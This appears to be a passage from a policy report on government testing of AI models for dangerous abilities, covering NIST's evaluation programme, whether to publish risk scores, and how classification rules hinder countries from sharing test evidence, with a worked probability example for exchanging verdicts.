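NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* lists three initial tasks, on quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos, and none is a misuse test. The programme began with results from one model. NIST plans to handle "controlled unclassified information", a category of sensitive government data below classified, so the platform could not hold weapon designs. NIST also warns that scores on so few tasks may not apply to new ones, though it expects to generalise more once it has many.

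A public leaderboard is also a poor way to report dangerous abilities, because it would show criminals which model to use. NIST could instead give those scores only to developers and data owners. This would bring back the problem of secret results, but the people who supplied the data could at least check them.

### Sharing evidence between countries

None of these routes works across borders, because a security clearance from one country gives its holder no right to another's secrets. If American specialists found that a model could work out part of a weapon design, they would have to show foreign colleagues the answer and explain why it was right to convince them, which would mean handing over Restricted Data. The United States has exchanged nuclear weapons information with Britain under a 1958 agreement, but most countries have no comparable agreement. It is also unclear whether an agreement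 made for weapons programmes would cover tests of a company's chatbot.

The UK institute's access to models depends on the American government as well as the developers. Simula notes that the June export control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 barred access by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". That wording covered British government testers and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

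Countries can share much more when neither the test nor the model is secret, as the British and American centres did in their joint assessment of Kimi K3. Once a developer has released a model's weights, any country can run its own tests, but too late to stop the release.

For secret tests, governments could exchange verdicts without the evidence. Suppose that one model in five is dangerous, and that each country's test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If one country flags a model, the chance that it is really dangerous is

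(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

If a second country flags it too, and the two tests make their mistakes independently, the chance rises to about 95%. But if both countries copied the same test or consulted the same experts, the second result might add almost no evidence. Neither government could easily tell which was true without asking how the other's test worked, and that may also be classified.
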